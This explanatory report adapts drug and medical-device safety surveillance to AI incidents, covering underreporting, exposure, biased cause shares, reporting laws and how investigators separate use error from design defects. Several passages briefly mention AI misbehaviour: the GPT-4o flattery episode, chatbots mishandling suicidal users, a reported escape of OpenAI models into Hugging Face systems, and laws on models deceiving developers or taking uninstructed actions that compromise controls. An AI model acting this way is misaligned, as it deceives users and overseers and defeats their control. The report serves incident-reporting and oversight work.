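Using either method on AI requires collecting the right kind of reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that collects reports about a specific system from the people it affects, combines them over time and leads to action when a pattern emerges. They know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They think the news events in existing incident databases allow little more than rough counts by type and severity.

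Social media did a similar job informally during the GPT-4o episode, when OpenAI could see from likes and shares that many users had the same complaint. But the model's flattery was widespread and easy to joke about, and a dull fault that affected only a few people would not get the same attention. A formal mechanism would have its own weaknesses, including coordinated false complaints and users who never learn they can report.

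Even with good reports, analysts would have to decide what each row of the table represents. In medicine, a row usually represents a drug. For AI, it could represent a model or one of the many products built on it, and the choice can determine whether a signal appears.

Suppose ten products, including the clinic's prescribing assistant, use the same model, and each has 200 reports. Among 15,000 reports about other systems, 2% concern wrong numbers. If a bug in the assistant's own software raises its share of wrong-number reports to 12% while the other nine products stay at 2%, a row for the assistant gives a PRR of 6. A row for the model gives only 1.5, because the other products dilute the excess. Now suppose the model is at fault and the share is 3.5% for all ten products. Each product then has seven reports of wrong numbers, too few to rule out chance, while a row for the model has 70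 and gives a clear signal. Analysts would therefore need to try both kinds of row, which they can do only if each report identifies the product and the model behind it.

Frequent updates leave even fewer reports for each version of a model. If a developer replaces its model every month, 12 reports spread over half a year average two per version, below the usual minimum of three. Pooling the versions raises the count but can hide a fault that only one of them had. Dai and colleagues suggest that their test could compare batches of a medicine, and it could compare versions of a model in the same way. The test would need each version's share of total use. The developer has that figure, but outsiders may not even know when the version changed.

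The columns need agreed terms. Drug databases use a standard medical dictionary. Without one, one person might report the clinic's error as "wrong dose" and another as "hallucination", which would split the count. The comparison group matters just as much. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* compared mRNA vaccines with smallpox vaccines, which have a known link to myocarditis, and got an ROR of 0.12 for myocarditis, even though mRNA vaccines also cause it. With AI, it is easy to make the opposite mistake. Any medical assistant will appear to have an alarming excess of dosing errors when compared with a database full of deepfakes, so a fairer comparison would be with other medical assistants.

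### Why an excess does not identify the cause

If the clinic's assistant does have more reports of doubled doses than its competitors, that is a good reason to investigate it. But a report of a doubled dose goes into the same cell whether the cause was a misaligned objective, a capability failure or an implementation bug, so the ratio would be the same in each case.

Splitting the reports further, by product and date, can narrow the search for a cause. An excess in one product suggests a fault in that product's software or in how its vendor set it up. An excess in every product that uses a model suggests a shared cause, but that could be what training rewarded, a gap in the model's knowledge or a bug on the developer's servers. An excess that starts with an update suggests that the update caused it, but the update may have changed the model's training, its knowledge and the servers together.

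A pattern among the people harmed can be just as ambiguous. Combined reports might reveal, for example, that an AI scribe tends to make errors when patients must take medicines on a schedule (Dai et al., 2026). The model might be bad at handling schedules, the software might drop the times before they reach the model, or training might have rewarded short notes that omit them. To find out which, a hospital would have to check what the model received in some of the reported cases.

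## How many incidents go unreported, and how does that distort the causes we see?

A spontaneous report exists only if someone notices a harm, suspects what caused it and takes the time to write it down, and most harms are never reported. Researchers have measured how many drug reactions go unreported. For AI there are only a few partial comparisons, but they are enough to cast doubt on any count of causes that relies on news reports.

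### Measuring what nobody reported

To count missing reports, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. For example, they can go through the records of every patient on a ward for several months, list each adverse reaction they find, and check how many reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combines 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with some form of intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

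Serious reactions were more likely to be reported in some settings. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median was 95% even for serious reactions.

Estimates of how many incidents are reported depend heavily on how the total is counted, as a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis shows. This is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. For *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues contacted 22 burn centres, 14 of which had admitted a total of 250 cases. By that count, 10% of cases were reported. They also searched hospital discharge records and found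 4,349 admissions under a diagnosis code that covers several skin conditions. They estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which lowers the reported share to 4%. The first figure leaves out patients treated elsewhere, and the second depends on the 15.5% estimate, but both are very low for a reaction that is so hard to overlook.

Some hospitals report a much larger share of reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian hospital that filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The older estimates may also be out of date, since reporting rules and habits have changed. The 94% figure is therefore a poor guess for any particular hospital today, and there is no reason to assume it applies to AI.

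### Late and misfiled device reports

Device manufacturers are legally required to report adverse events, but their reports can be late or inaccurate. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers must report within 30 days of learning of an event, and 71% of the reports met that deadline, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Another 4.5% arrived within six months, and 9.1% took longer. The rest, almost one in six, had missing or invalid dates.

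Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. A company that files a year's backlog in one week can appear to have a sudden outbreak of failures. The 30-day reporting period starts only when the manufacturer learns of the event, so a company that doesn't look for problems can leave them unreported without missing a deadline.

Other reports arrive in the wrong category. The FDA requires a manufacturer to file an event as a death if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause of death is unknown. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) used software to search the text of reports for patients who had died, and estimated that about 17% of events in which a patient died were in other categories, such as injury or malfunction, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary. The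 category matters because FDA staff read every death report but lack the capacity to read most others, according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists.

### Why people stay silent, and what changes that

Aung and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies of health professionals. The most common attitudes linked to underreporting were ignorance of the rules (95%), lethargy (77%) and diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion (72%). Fear, for example of a lawsuit, was the least common (24%). In a separate survey, physicians' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (75.6%), that it was too trivial (71.1%) and that they weren't sure the drug had caused it (66.3%). The last reason is a misunderstanding, since a reporter needs only a suspicion.

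Patients have similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients didn't recognize a reaction, didn't know they could report it or didn't know how. Other patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or had seen nothing happen after an earlier report.

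Opening the system to patients adds reports slowly at first. The European Union gave all patients the right to report directly in 2012, but Costa and colleagues put patients' share at only 9% of reports in 2014. A new duty on companies had a much larger effect in Germany. The same EU reform required drug companies to start forwarding every non-serious report to the European database by November 2017. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with outpatient prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018.

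Almost all the growth came from consumers' reports of non-serious reactions. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 from 2012 to 2020. The duty probably moved complaints from the companies' files into the regulator's database without revealing many more serious harms. Germany had introduced online reporting in 2009, and package leaflets had invited reports since 2013, so neither explains a jump in 2018.

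Evidence on other remedies is weaker. Aung and colleagues found little evidence that training improves how hospitals handle drug reactions. Research in other safety-critical industries suggests that confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly affect how many incidents people record, but no comparable estimate exists for medicine. If fear is the least common reason doctors don't report, protecting them will recover only some of the missing reports. Companies with products to defend, however, may fear reporting more than doctors do.

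### Press reports against official crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare AI incidents gathered from press coverage with mandatory reports. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

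The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly figures were barely correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in step and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Press reports often arrive late, so the team also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was only 0.199, which chance could explain.

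We can't calculate a reporting rate for AI incidents from the gap, because the two sources cover different events. The DMV receives reports of minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database includes some incidents outside California, and some in which a human was supervising a Tesla. The weak correlation is more worrying than the gap. If journalists covered a steady 10% of collisions, more stories would still indicate more collisions, but here the two were almost unrelated.

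### AI incidents in company filings

Company reports to investors are a possible second source of information about incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from the 12 months after the incident.

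Company filings identified only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). For three more, the company disclosed a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. The researchers read every filing in full for 40 of the 300 undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

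These companies didn't necessarily break any rule. US securities law generally requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents cost a large company little. The few incidents that appeared in filings tended to have financial or legal consequences, such as a reported impact of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Unlike the drug studies, this study started with incidents already reported in the press and measured whether companies mentioned them, so it can't show how many incidents stayed secret. It does show that investor filings can't provide the second count that AI needs. It also suggests that filings would give a biased picture of causes, because an expensive failure is much more likely to appear in them than a cheap one with the same cause.

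### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. That also depends on exposure, the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred, such as doses, miles or conversations. The number of reports combines three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If the clinic's assistant drafts three times as many prescriptions this year and reports of doubled doses also triple, each prescription may be as safe as before. For self-driving cars, researchers can account for increased use by dividing incidents by miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the database's monthly incident count was almost flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles appeared to decline. That decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the risk may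 not have changed.

Nobody publishes an equivalent of miles driven for most AI systems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately from whatever public data exist, then comparing two periods. An analyst first fixes a precise question: among whom, doing what, how many harmful events occur, and over what time? Their main example asks how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations where US users sought support about them. They compared 2024 with 2025 in three steps:

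1. They estimated the number of people in the United States who used chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user figures, its US share and its share of AI web traffic. The estimate rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
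3. OpenAI had also published test results for its models. From these, the team estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying those rates to all chatbots gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure grew threefold, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure rises while harm per unit of exposure falls. The label can apply even when more people are hurt, as in this case. If exposure and harm per unit both rise, the pattern is "escalating". If exposure falls but harm per unit rises, it is "concentrating", and if both fall, it is "receding". When the data can't support any of these labels, the pattern is "unclassifiable".

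The team estimated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rates, so the fall in harm per conversation is the improvement in OpenAI's own tests, applied to every other chatbot as well. Companion apps popular with teenagers might not have improved at all. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. When the team allowed for rough errors in its estimates, 58.6% of simulations came out as "mitigating", 31.6% as "unclassifiable" and 9.8% as "escalating".

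The same exercise shows how little we would have learned from the incident databases. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One of the 12 covered OpenAI's statement about its users. Counting the people covered by this and one other broad entry raised the 2025 total from about a dozen to between 10,014 and 110,025. A trend based on those totals would mostly reflect one company's decision to publish a statistic.

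Comparing two periods can cancel out underreporting, but only if people report the same share of harms in both. If a database captures 2% of incidents in both years, the ratio between the years is correct. In the German drug figures, Dubrall and colleagues divided by the number of patients, but the rate still more than doubled in a year because the reporting rules had changed.

### A phase instead of a rate

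Abraham and colleagues take a different approach, modelled on how health agencies describe an epidemic when case counts are unreliable. They track one type of incident over many months and place it in one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning that incidents persist at a high rate
- endemic and mitigated
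- rare and mitigated

Software first corrects the monthly counts, as far as the data allow, for late reports, changes in exposure and media attention. It then looks for points where the pattern shifts, and experts decide which phase the evidence supports. Mengesha's method shows the direction of change between two periods, so it would miss a spike that began and ended within one of them. The phase model can show such a spike, but it needs a long series of incidents and more judgement.

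The software alone did little better than chance. Using the same classification rules for the press incidents and California's official collisions, it assigned both series the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). The team then read the incident reports as an expert panel might, and picked out Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. Two of these matched important shifts in the official data. That is encouraging, but the team had already analysed the official data, so the test wasn't blind.

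The two methods classify deepfakes differently. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and called deepfake incidents "endemic and unmitigated". Their full set of rules produced "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode that result because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk. Mengesha and colleagues judged deepfake scams "unclassifiable", since attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. That judgment seems better supported, because GitHub popularity is a poor guide to how often criminals use a tool.

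### How reporting changes the mix of causes

Suppose investigators could somehow establish the cause of every reported incident. The proportions could still be wrong, because some causes produce incidents that people are more likely to report. If Nₖ is the true number of incidents with cause k, and rₖ is the share of them that somebody reports, then

observed share of cause k = Nₖrₖ ÷ Σⱼ Nⱼrⱼ

where the sum covers all causes. In an invented year with 1,000 incidents, misaligned objectives make headlines, capability failures occasionally do, and engineers quietly fix most bugs.

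| Cause | True incidents | True share | Share reported | Reports | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned objective | 100 | 10% | 20% | 20 | 36% |
| Capability failure | 600 | 60% | 5% | 30 | 54% |
| Implementation bug | 300 | 30% | 2% | 6 | 11% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 5.6% | 56 | 100% |

The observed shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. They overstate misaligned objectives by a factor of more than three and understate bugs by a factor of about three. A safety budget based on these shares would give misaligned objectives over three times as much money as bugs, although bugs caused three times as many incidents.

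The distortion comes from differences in reporting rates between causes, not from the overall rate of underreporting. About 94% of the incidents in the table go unreported, but if every cause had the same 5.6% chance of a report, the expected shares would be correct. Collecting more reports of the kind that people already send would increase the distortion.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. An assistant that has learned to write whatever clinicians approve may produce errors that clinicians don't notice, while a bug that crashes a service for an afternoon annoys thousands of people at once. If people reported 2% of misaligned objectives, 5% of capability failures and 20% of bugs, 65% of the reports would be about bugs and 2% about misaligned objectives.

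Drug reporting can also distort the causes we see. Pharmacologists distinguish type A reactions, which follow predictably from what a drug does, from type B reactions, which are unpredictable and often involve the immune system. Low blood pressure from a blood-pressure drug is type A, and a severe allergic reaction to penicillin is type B. In an Australian study of 555 reactions, type B made up 73.7% of the reactions that staff reported, and type A made up 23.1%. Aung and colleagues suggest that staff may see type B reactions as more harmful. Someone who read only the reports could easily conclude that unpredictable reactions are the main danger of medicines.

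If analysts knew the reporting rates, they could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. For example, 20 reported misaligned objectives divided by a reporting rate of 0.20 gives the actual 100. They could estimate the rates as the drug researchers did. A clinic could check every prescription in a random sample, find the cause of each error, and see which errors anyone had reported. This would also show the true mix of causes directly, though only for one product, and only if the clinic could tell the causes apart.

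### Which events the law covers

Legal duties could reduce underreporting, but each law covers only certain events. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing laws as narrow and fragmented.

| Law | Who must report | Which events |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
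| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is injured; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Broadly similar: catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control |

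Although a patient broke a wrist, the clinic's doubled prescription falls outside the two state laws because nothing catastrophic happened and nobody lost control of the model. The EU Act might cover it if the assistant qualified as a high-risk system and the injury as serious. Neither state law requires the reports to be public, and the EU does not have to combine or publish its reports, so researchers may gain little new data from any of the three laws.

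Even a dramatic incident can fall below a reporting threshold. California officials said that the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the think tank GovAI on 18 September 2026.

The US federal government is building its own channel for reporting AI incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions directed by an attacker don't qualify. The White House has also said that developers must disclose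 incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

These definitions will change the mix of causes that gets reported. A channel for uninstructed actions will collect far more incidents that look like misaligned objectives than wrong dosages or billing errors. Suppose such a rule raised the reporting rate for misaligned objectives in the invented example from 20% to 80% and left the other rates alone. Misaligned objectives would then rise from 36% to 69% of reported incidents, even if AI systems behaved the same. Analysts therefore need to record which rule, if any, prompted each report.

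### Near misses, safe harbour and the cost of reading reports

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on the data that developers must preserve, independent investigation of the most serious cases, and follow-up checks that developers have fixed what failed. One argument for including near misses is that harm often depends on luck, such as whether a nurse double-checks a prescription, so near misses can reveal a recurring fault before anyone is hurt.

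Another proposal is to pilot safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Without such protection, Hoefer explains, a candid report gives a plaintiff or prosecutor evidence of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. But if the clinic's vendor admits to sending the morning dose twice and the patient's lawyers can't use the admission, the patient may find it harder to win compensation. A narrower version could protect the report itself but leave the underlying logs and emails available to a court. Neither GovAI's summary nor the medical research measures how many more reports safe harbour would produce.

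The main objection to wider reporting duties is that they can bury investigators in reports of little value. Suppose an AI assistant drafts 10,000 prescriptions a day and doubles the dose in 1 of every 1,000. If nurses caught every error, there would still be 3,650 near misses a year to report. One fault in one product would then produce more than twice as many incidents as the AI Incident Database has ever collected.

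Evidence from medicine partly supports this objection. The German duty more than doubled the reporting rate without increasing serious reports, and between 2012 and 2020 the number of consumer reports that omitted the patient's age rose 13.9-fold. Many reports also lack the facts needed to assess causality. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to do so. If the FDA can't read most of its device reports, receiving more won't necessarily make devices safer.

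A report that regulators class as non-serious can still matter to the patient. Dubrall and colleagues note that dizziness, nausea and headache usually fall into that category, even when they are clinically severe. Software can sort reports far faster than staff, but it can't supply a date or a log that the reporter left out.

Much of the reporting burden comes from requiring a separate report for every event. Wei and Heim discuss requiring developers to report events above a severity threshold and letting anyone report the rest voluntarily. For frequent near misses, a regulator could ask for a monthly summary instead. The vendor would state how many doubled doses nurses caught, how many prescriptions the assistant drafted, and what it learned about the cause by examining a random sample. A one-page summary would be more useful than 300 separate reports because it would include the exposure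 and would not depend on which errors people chose to mention.

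## How do device investigators separate a user's error from a design defect?

The clinic's nurse approved the doubled prescription within seconds, and the vendor could easily name that mistake as the cause. Device manufacturers can often give a similar explanation, that the product correctly followed a user's wrong instruction. Investigators then have to find out whether the product made the mistake likely.

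US rules require a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury that its device may have "caused or contributed to", even if a user made a mistake (21 CFR 803). FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) lists six ways a device can cause or contribute to such harm: failure, malfunction, inadequate design, manufacture, labelling and user error.

The FDA counts a user's mistake as one way a device can contribute to an incident, because these mistakes often reflect problems with the labelling, the user interface or another part of the design. One nurse who enters the wrong dose may look careless, but if 20 nurses in ten hospitals enter the same wrong dose on the same model of pump, the keypad is a likelier explanation. Nobody will see that pattern unless the reports reach the same place.

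### Correct use, use error and abnormal use

The main international standard on this subject is IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2015). It warns that many devices developed without attention to usability are hard to learn and use, while patients and other less skilled people increasingly have to operate them. It sets out a process for finding and reducing the mistakes that result.

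The standard divides use into normal and abnormal use. According to IEC, normal use includes correct use and use errors, so manufacturers have to assess the risks of both. Abnormal use is deliberate conduct that violates normal use and that the manufacturer can't reasonably control through the interface. Manufacturers can use the standard's process to identify abnormal use, but the process doesn't cover its risks.

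| Type of use | Example with an infusion pump | Does the usability process cover the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | A nurse enters the prescribed dose and the right drug concentration | Yes |
| Use error | A nurse accepts a wrong concentration that the screen has filled in | Yes |
| Abnormal use | An employee tampers with the pump to steal morphine | No |

The FDA's guidance on human factors, which ACRP's *Device Use Error* reproduces, defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. It must also lead to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that harmed someone or could have. Carelessness is not part of the definition, which is the main argument for saying "use error" instead of "user error". Calling an event a "user error" points to a person before anyone has investigated, while "use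 error" leaves the reason open. However, the FDA's reporting guidance treats the two terms as synonyms, and its regulations still list "user error".

Use error can be hard to distinguish from abnormal use. A nurse who silences an alarm that has gone off 200 times in one shift is acting deliberately, but the manufacturer could probably have prevented many of the false alarms. Medtec China points out that the FDA and the IEC describe use differently, which confuses manufacturers. According to the consultancy Johner Institute, many people take "misuse" to mean acting with bad intentions, which the definitions don't require. It also says that whether an action is foreseeable doesn't depend on whether it is deliberate. The risk management standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they may have to plan for conduct that the usability standard leaves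 out.

### From an observed problem to a conclusion

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains a shared set of codes for device reports. In the coding guide IMDRF (2026), four groups of codes take an investigator from the event to its cause:

1. The *device problem* is what people observed, such as a pump delivering too much medicine.
2. The *type of investigation* is what somebody did to find out why, such as testing the pump or reading its log.
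3. The *finding* is what that work revealed.
4. The *conclusion* is the root cause.

Other codes cover the component involved and the harm to the patient. IMDRF wants the device problem to be factual, not speculative. If a pump's low-battery alarm sounds, the alarm is working normally, and the problem to record is that the battery ran down too soon. The conclusion may change as the investigation continues, but the problem codes must reflect what people observed at the time.

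Recording the type of investigation is especially useful because these codes show what investigators did to reach a conclusion. The "known" and "potential" labels in the AI Incident Database show only how sure an annotator felt.

The table below lists the conclusions that matter most here. The definitions of the training, labelling and user codes come from *Annex D 日本語訳*, a translation of the list by PMDA, a Japanese regulator.

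| Conclusion | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Design | D01 | The device's design caused the event |
| Manufacturing | D03 | Something went wrong in making the device |
| Training | D08 | Users had not received adequate training |
| Labelling | D09 | The label or instructions caused the problem |
| User | D11 | The user caused all or part of the event |
| Failure to follow instructions | D1101 | A more specific version of D11 |
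| Cause not established | D15 | The investigation ended without finding the cause |
| AI training or validation | D19 | The way the developer trained or validated an AI system caused the event |

Investigators can choose more than one conclusion. While an investigation is still under way, they can use a separate code, "Conclusion Not Yet Available", but they can't use it in a final report. Readers can therefore tell an unfinished investigation from one that failed to find the cause.

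Another code under the "user" heading covers unintended use errors. *Unintended Use Error Caused or Contributed to Event*, an entry in the French catalogue of medical terms CISMeF, gives the FDA's definition, which attributes the event to "the interaction between the user and device". An investigator who chooses this code may have found a fault in the interaction, but anyone who counts only the main headings will count it under "user".

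IMDRF's worked examples show how much evidence is needed to blame a user. In one, a hospital reports that a patient monitor displayed a visual alarm but made no sound. The manufacturer examines the monitor and its log and finds no fault. The finding is "Device Problem Excluded", a code that IMDRF (2026) added in its latest release, and the conclusion is "Cause Not Established". Somebody might have turned the volume down, but the lack of a fault in the monitor doesn't prove it.

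In another example, a powered wheelchair reportedly moves into a busy junction by itself, and its user is hurt while trying to steer away. A technician finds that the owner missed scheduled brake maintenance, but this did not set the chair moving, and the technician finds nothing else that would have. IMDRF again gives "Cause Not Established".

The example of a broken hip implant is less convincing. A patient falls during intensive sport and the implant's stem breaks. The manufacturer finds no production fault and notes that the instructions rule out sport, so the conclusion is "Failure to Follow Instructions". The example doesn't show whether the patient ever saw those instructions, which usually go to the surgeon, or whether the stem should have survived such a fall. The conclusion may be right, but finding no production fault does not rule out the design, the labelling or poor advice from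 the hospital as a cause.

### A pump that did what the nurse told it

In a training slide, IMDRF shows an unconscious patient connected to an infusion pump and asks whether a device problem or user error caused an over-infusion. The answer can change during an investigation, as an invented case shows.

A doctor prescribes 2 mg of morphine an hour. The hospital usually stocks bags with 1 mg per millilitre, but today the pharmacy has sent bags with 5 mg per millilitre. The pump's screen fills in the usual concentration, and the nurse presses "confirm". The pump then calculates how fast to run:

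rate = dose ÷ concentration = 2 mg per hour ÷ 1 mg per ml = 2 ml per hour

Each millilitre really contains 5 mg, so the patient receives 10 mg an hour, five times the prescribed dose. A colleague finds the patient barely breathing and gives an antidote in time.

The manufacturer tests the pump and finds that it delivers exactly 2 ml an hour. The log shows that the nurse confirmed the wrong concentration, and the manual includes an instruction to check it against the bag. The manufacturer concludes that the nurse failed to follow instructions. Its facts are correct, but it hasn't examined why a trained nurse would accept the wrong concentration.

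Human factors testing can examine whether a device's design contributes to user error. Engineers identify the tasks in which a mistake could hurt somebody, then watch people who resemble the real users carry them out in realistic conditions, without coaching. The IEC standard calls for formative evaluations while the interface is being designed and a summative evaluation of the finished version.

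Here, 15 nurses set up the same pump with a 5 mg bag, and five accept the wrong concentration. Three of the five say afterwards that they thought the pump had read the concentration from the bag's barcode. The other two had pressed "confirm" on five harmless screens and did the same on the sixth. The engineers then leave the concentration blank so that users have to enter it, and 15 other nurses all enter it correctly. If the two screens were equally confusing, the chance that all five errors would occur with the old one would be about 2%.

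| Step | If the manufacturer tests only the pump | If it also tests the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | Too much medicine delivered | Too much medicine delivered |
| Type of investigation | Pump test and log review | Pump test, log review and test with nurses |
| Finding | The pump ran at the rate the nurse had set | A third of nurses accepted a wrong number that the screen had filled in |
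| Conclusion | Failure to follow instructions | Design, with use error as a contributing factor |

The first conclusion might lead the hospital to retrain one nurse. The second would lead the manufacturer to change the screen on every pump.

If one nurse in 100 makes a particular error, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 nurses in a test will make it. Testers therefore also have to look for hesitations and near mistakes, and ask people what they thought was happening. The test shows only that the screen can mislead trained nurses, so investigators still need the account of the nurse involved to find out whether it did so in this case.

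### Who writes the conclusion

Manufacturers usually write the conclusions themselves. According to FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, hospitals choose codes for the device problem, the component and the harm, while only manufacturers add codes for the investigation, finding and conclusion. This makes sense because the manufacturer has the design records, complaints from other hospitals and often the returned device, while a hospital may have seen the problem only once.

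The manufacturer also has reasons to blame the user. A design defect can lead to a recall, an expensive redesign and lawsuits, but if the nurse was at fault, the manufacturer may only need to send hospitals a letter reminding them to read the manual. Hospitals have the opposite incentive, because blaming the pump draws attention away from their own training and staffing.

The FDA's reporting guidance may strengthen the manufacturer's incentive to blame user error. If a manufacturer decides that an event resulted solely from user error, with no other performance issue and no device-related death or serious injury, it only has to keep the information in its complaint files, not report the event. Suppose ten other nurses accept the wrong concentration but notice the mistake before starting the pump. A manufacturer that attributes all ten events to user error doesn't have to report any of them,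 although together they are good evidence that the screen is confusing.

The investigation codes help outsiders judge a manufacturer's conclusion of user error. That conclusion deserves little confidence if the manufacturer tested only whether the pump worked, and more if representative users tried the same task on the same interface and rarely made the mistake.

### What reports on machine-learning devices show

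In 2023 David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia published an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about events from 2015 to 2021 involving devices that use machine learning. Device problems accounted for 93% of the events and use problems for 7%, but use problems were about four times as likely to harm a patient, according to HealthExec's *‘Maude’ analysis uncovers problematic AI patterns* (2023).

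Device problems may still have caused more harm overall. Of the 266 events, 43 (about 16%) involved actual harm. If use problems were four times as likely as device problems to cause harm, they would account for roughly ten of those 43 events, and device problems for the other 33. Reducing device problems could therefore prevent more of the reported harm, even though each use problem was more dangerous.

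Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* gives two examples of use problems. In one, a patient's blood sugar fell too low after the patient received insulin without the carbohydrates that the dosing software had recommended. In the other, people having heart attacks used home heart monitors, which displayed "normal sinus rhythm", and some delayed seeking care. The monitors could not detect heart attacks, and their makers had not intended them to. The users were wrong to rely on the result, but anyone with chest pain could easily take "normal" as reassurance. An investigator could reasonably classify the heart monitor case as a use error, a labelling problem or a design defect.

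The categories in the FDA's database can be unreliable. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes 275 reports about one blood glucose monitor, 231 of which were labelled "malfunction". It found that many of these reports attributed the event to user error instead of a device failure. In one case labelled a malfunction, the report said the user had loaded a cartridge of expired test strips. Neither the label nor the report shows whether the monitor could have detected the expired strips and refused to give a result.

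A larger and more recent study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), looked at recalls instead of harm. It followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, 43 of which (4.8%) manufacturers had recalled. The team searched US reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with each device.

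| Problem reported | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Interface between person and device | 7 | 4 (57%) |

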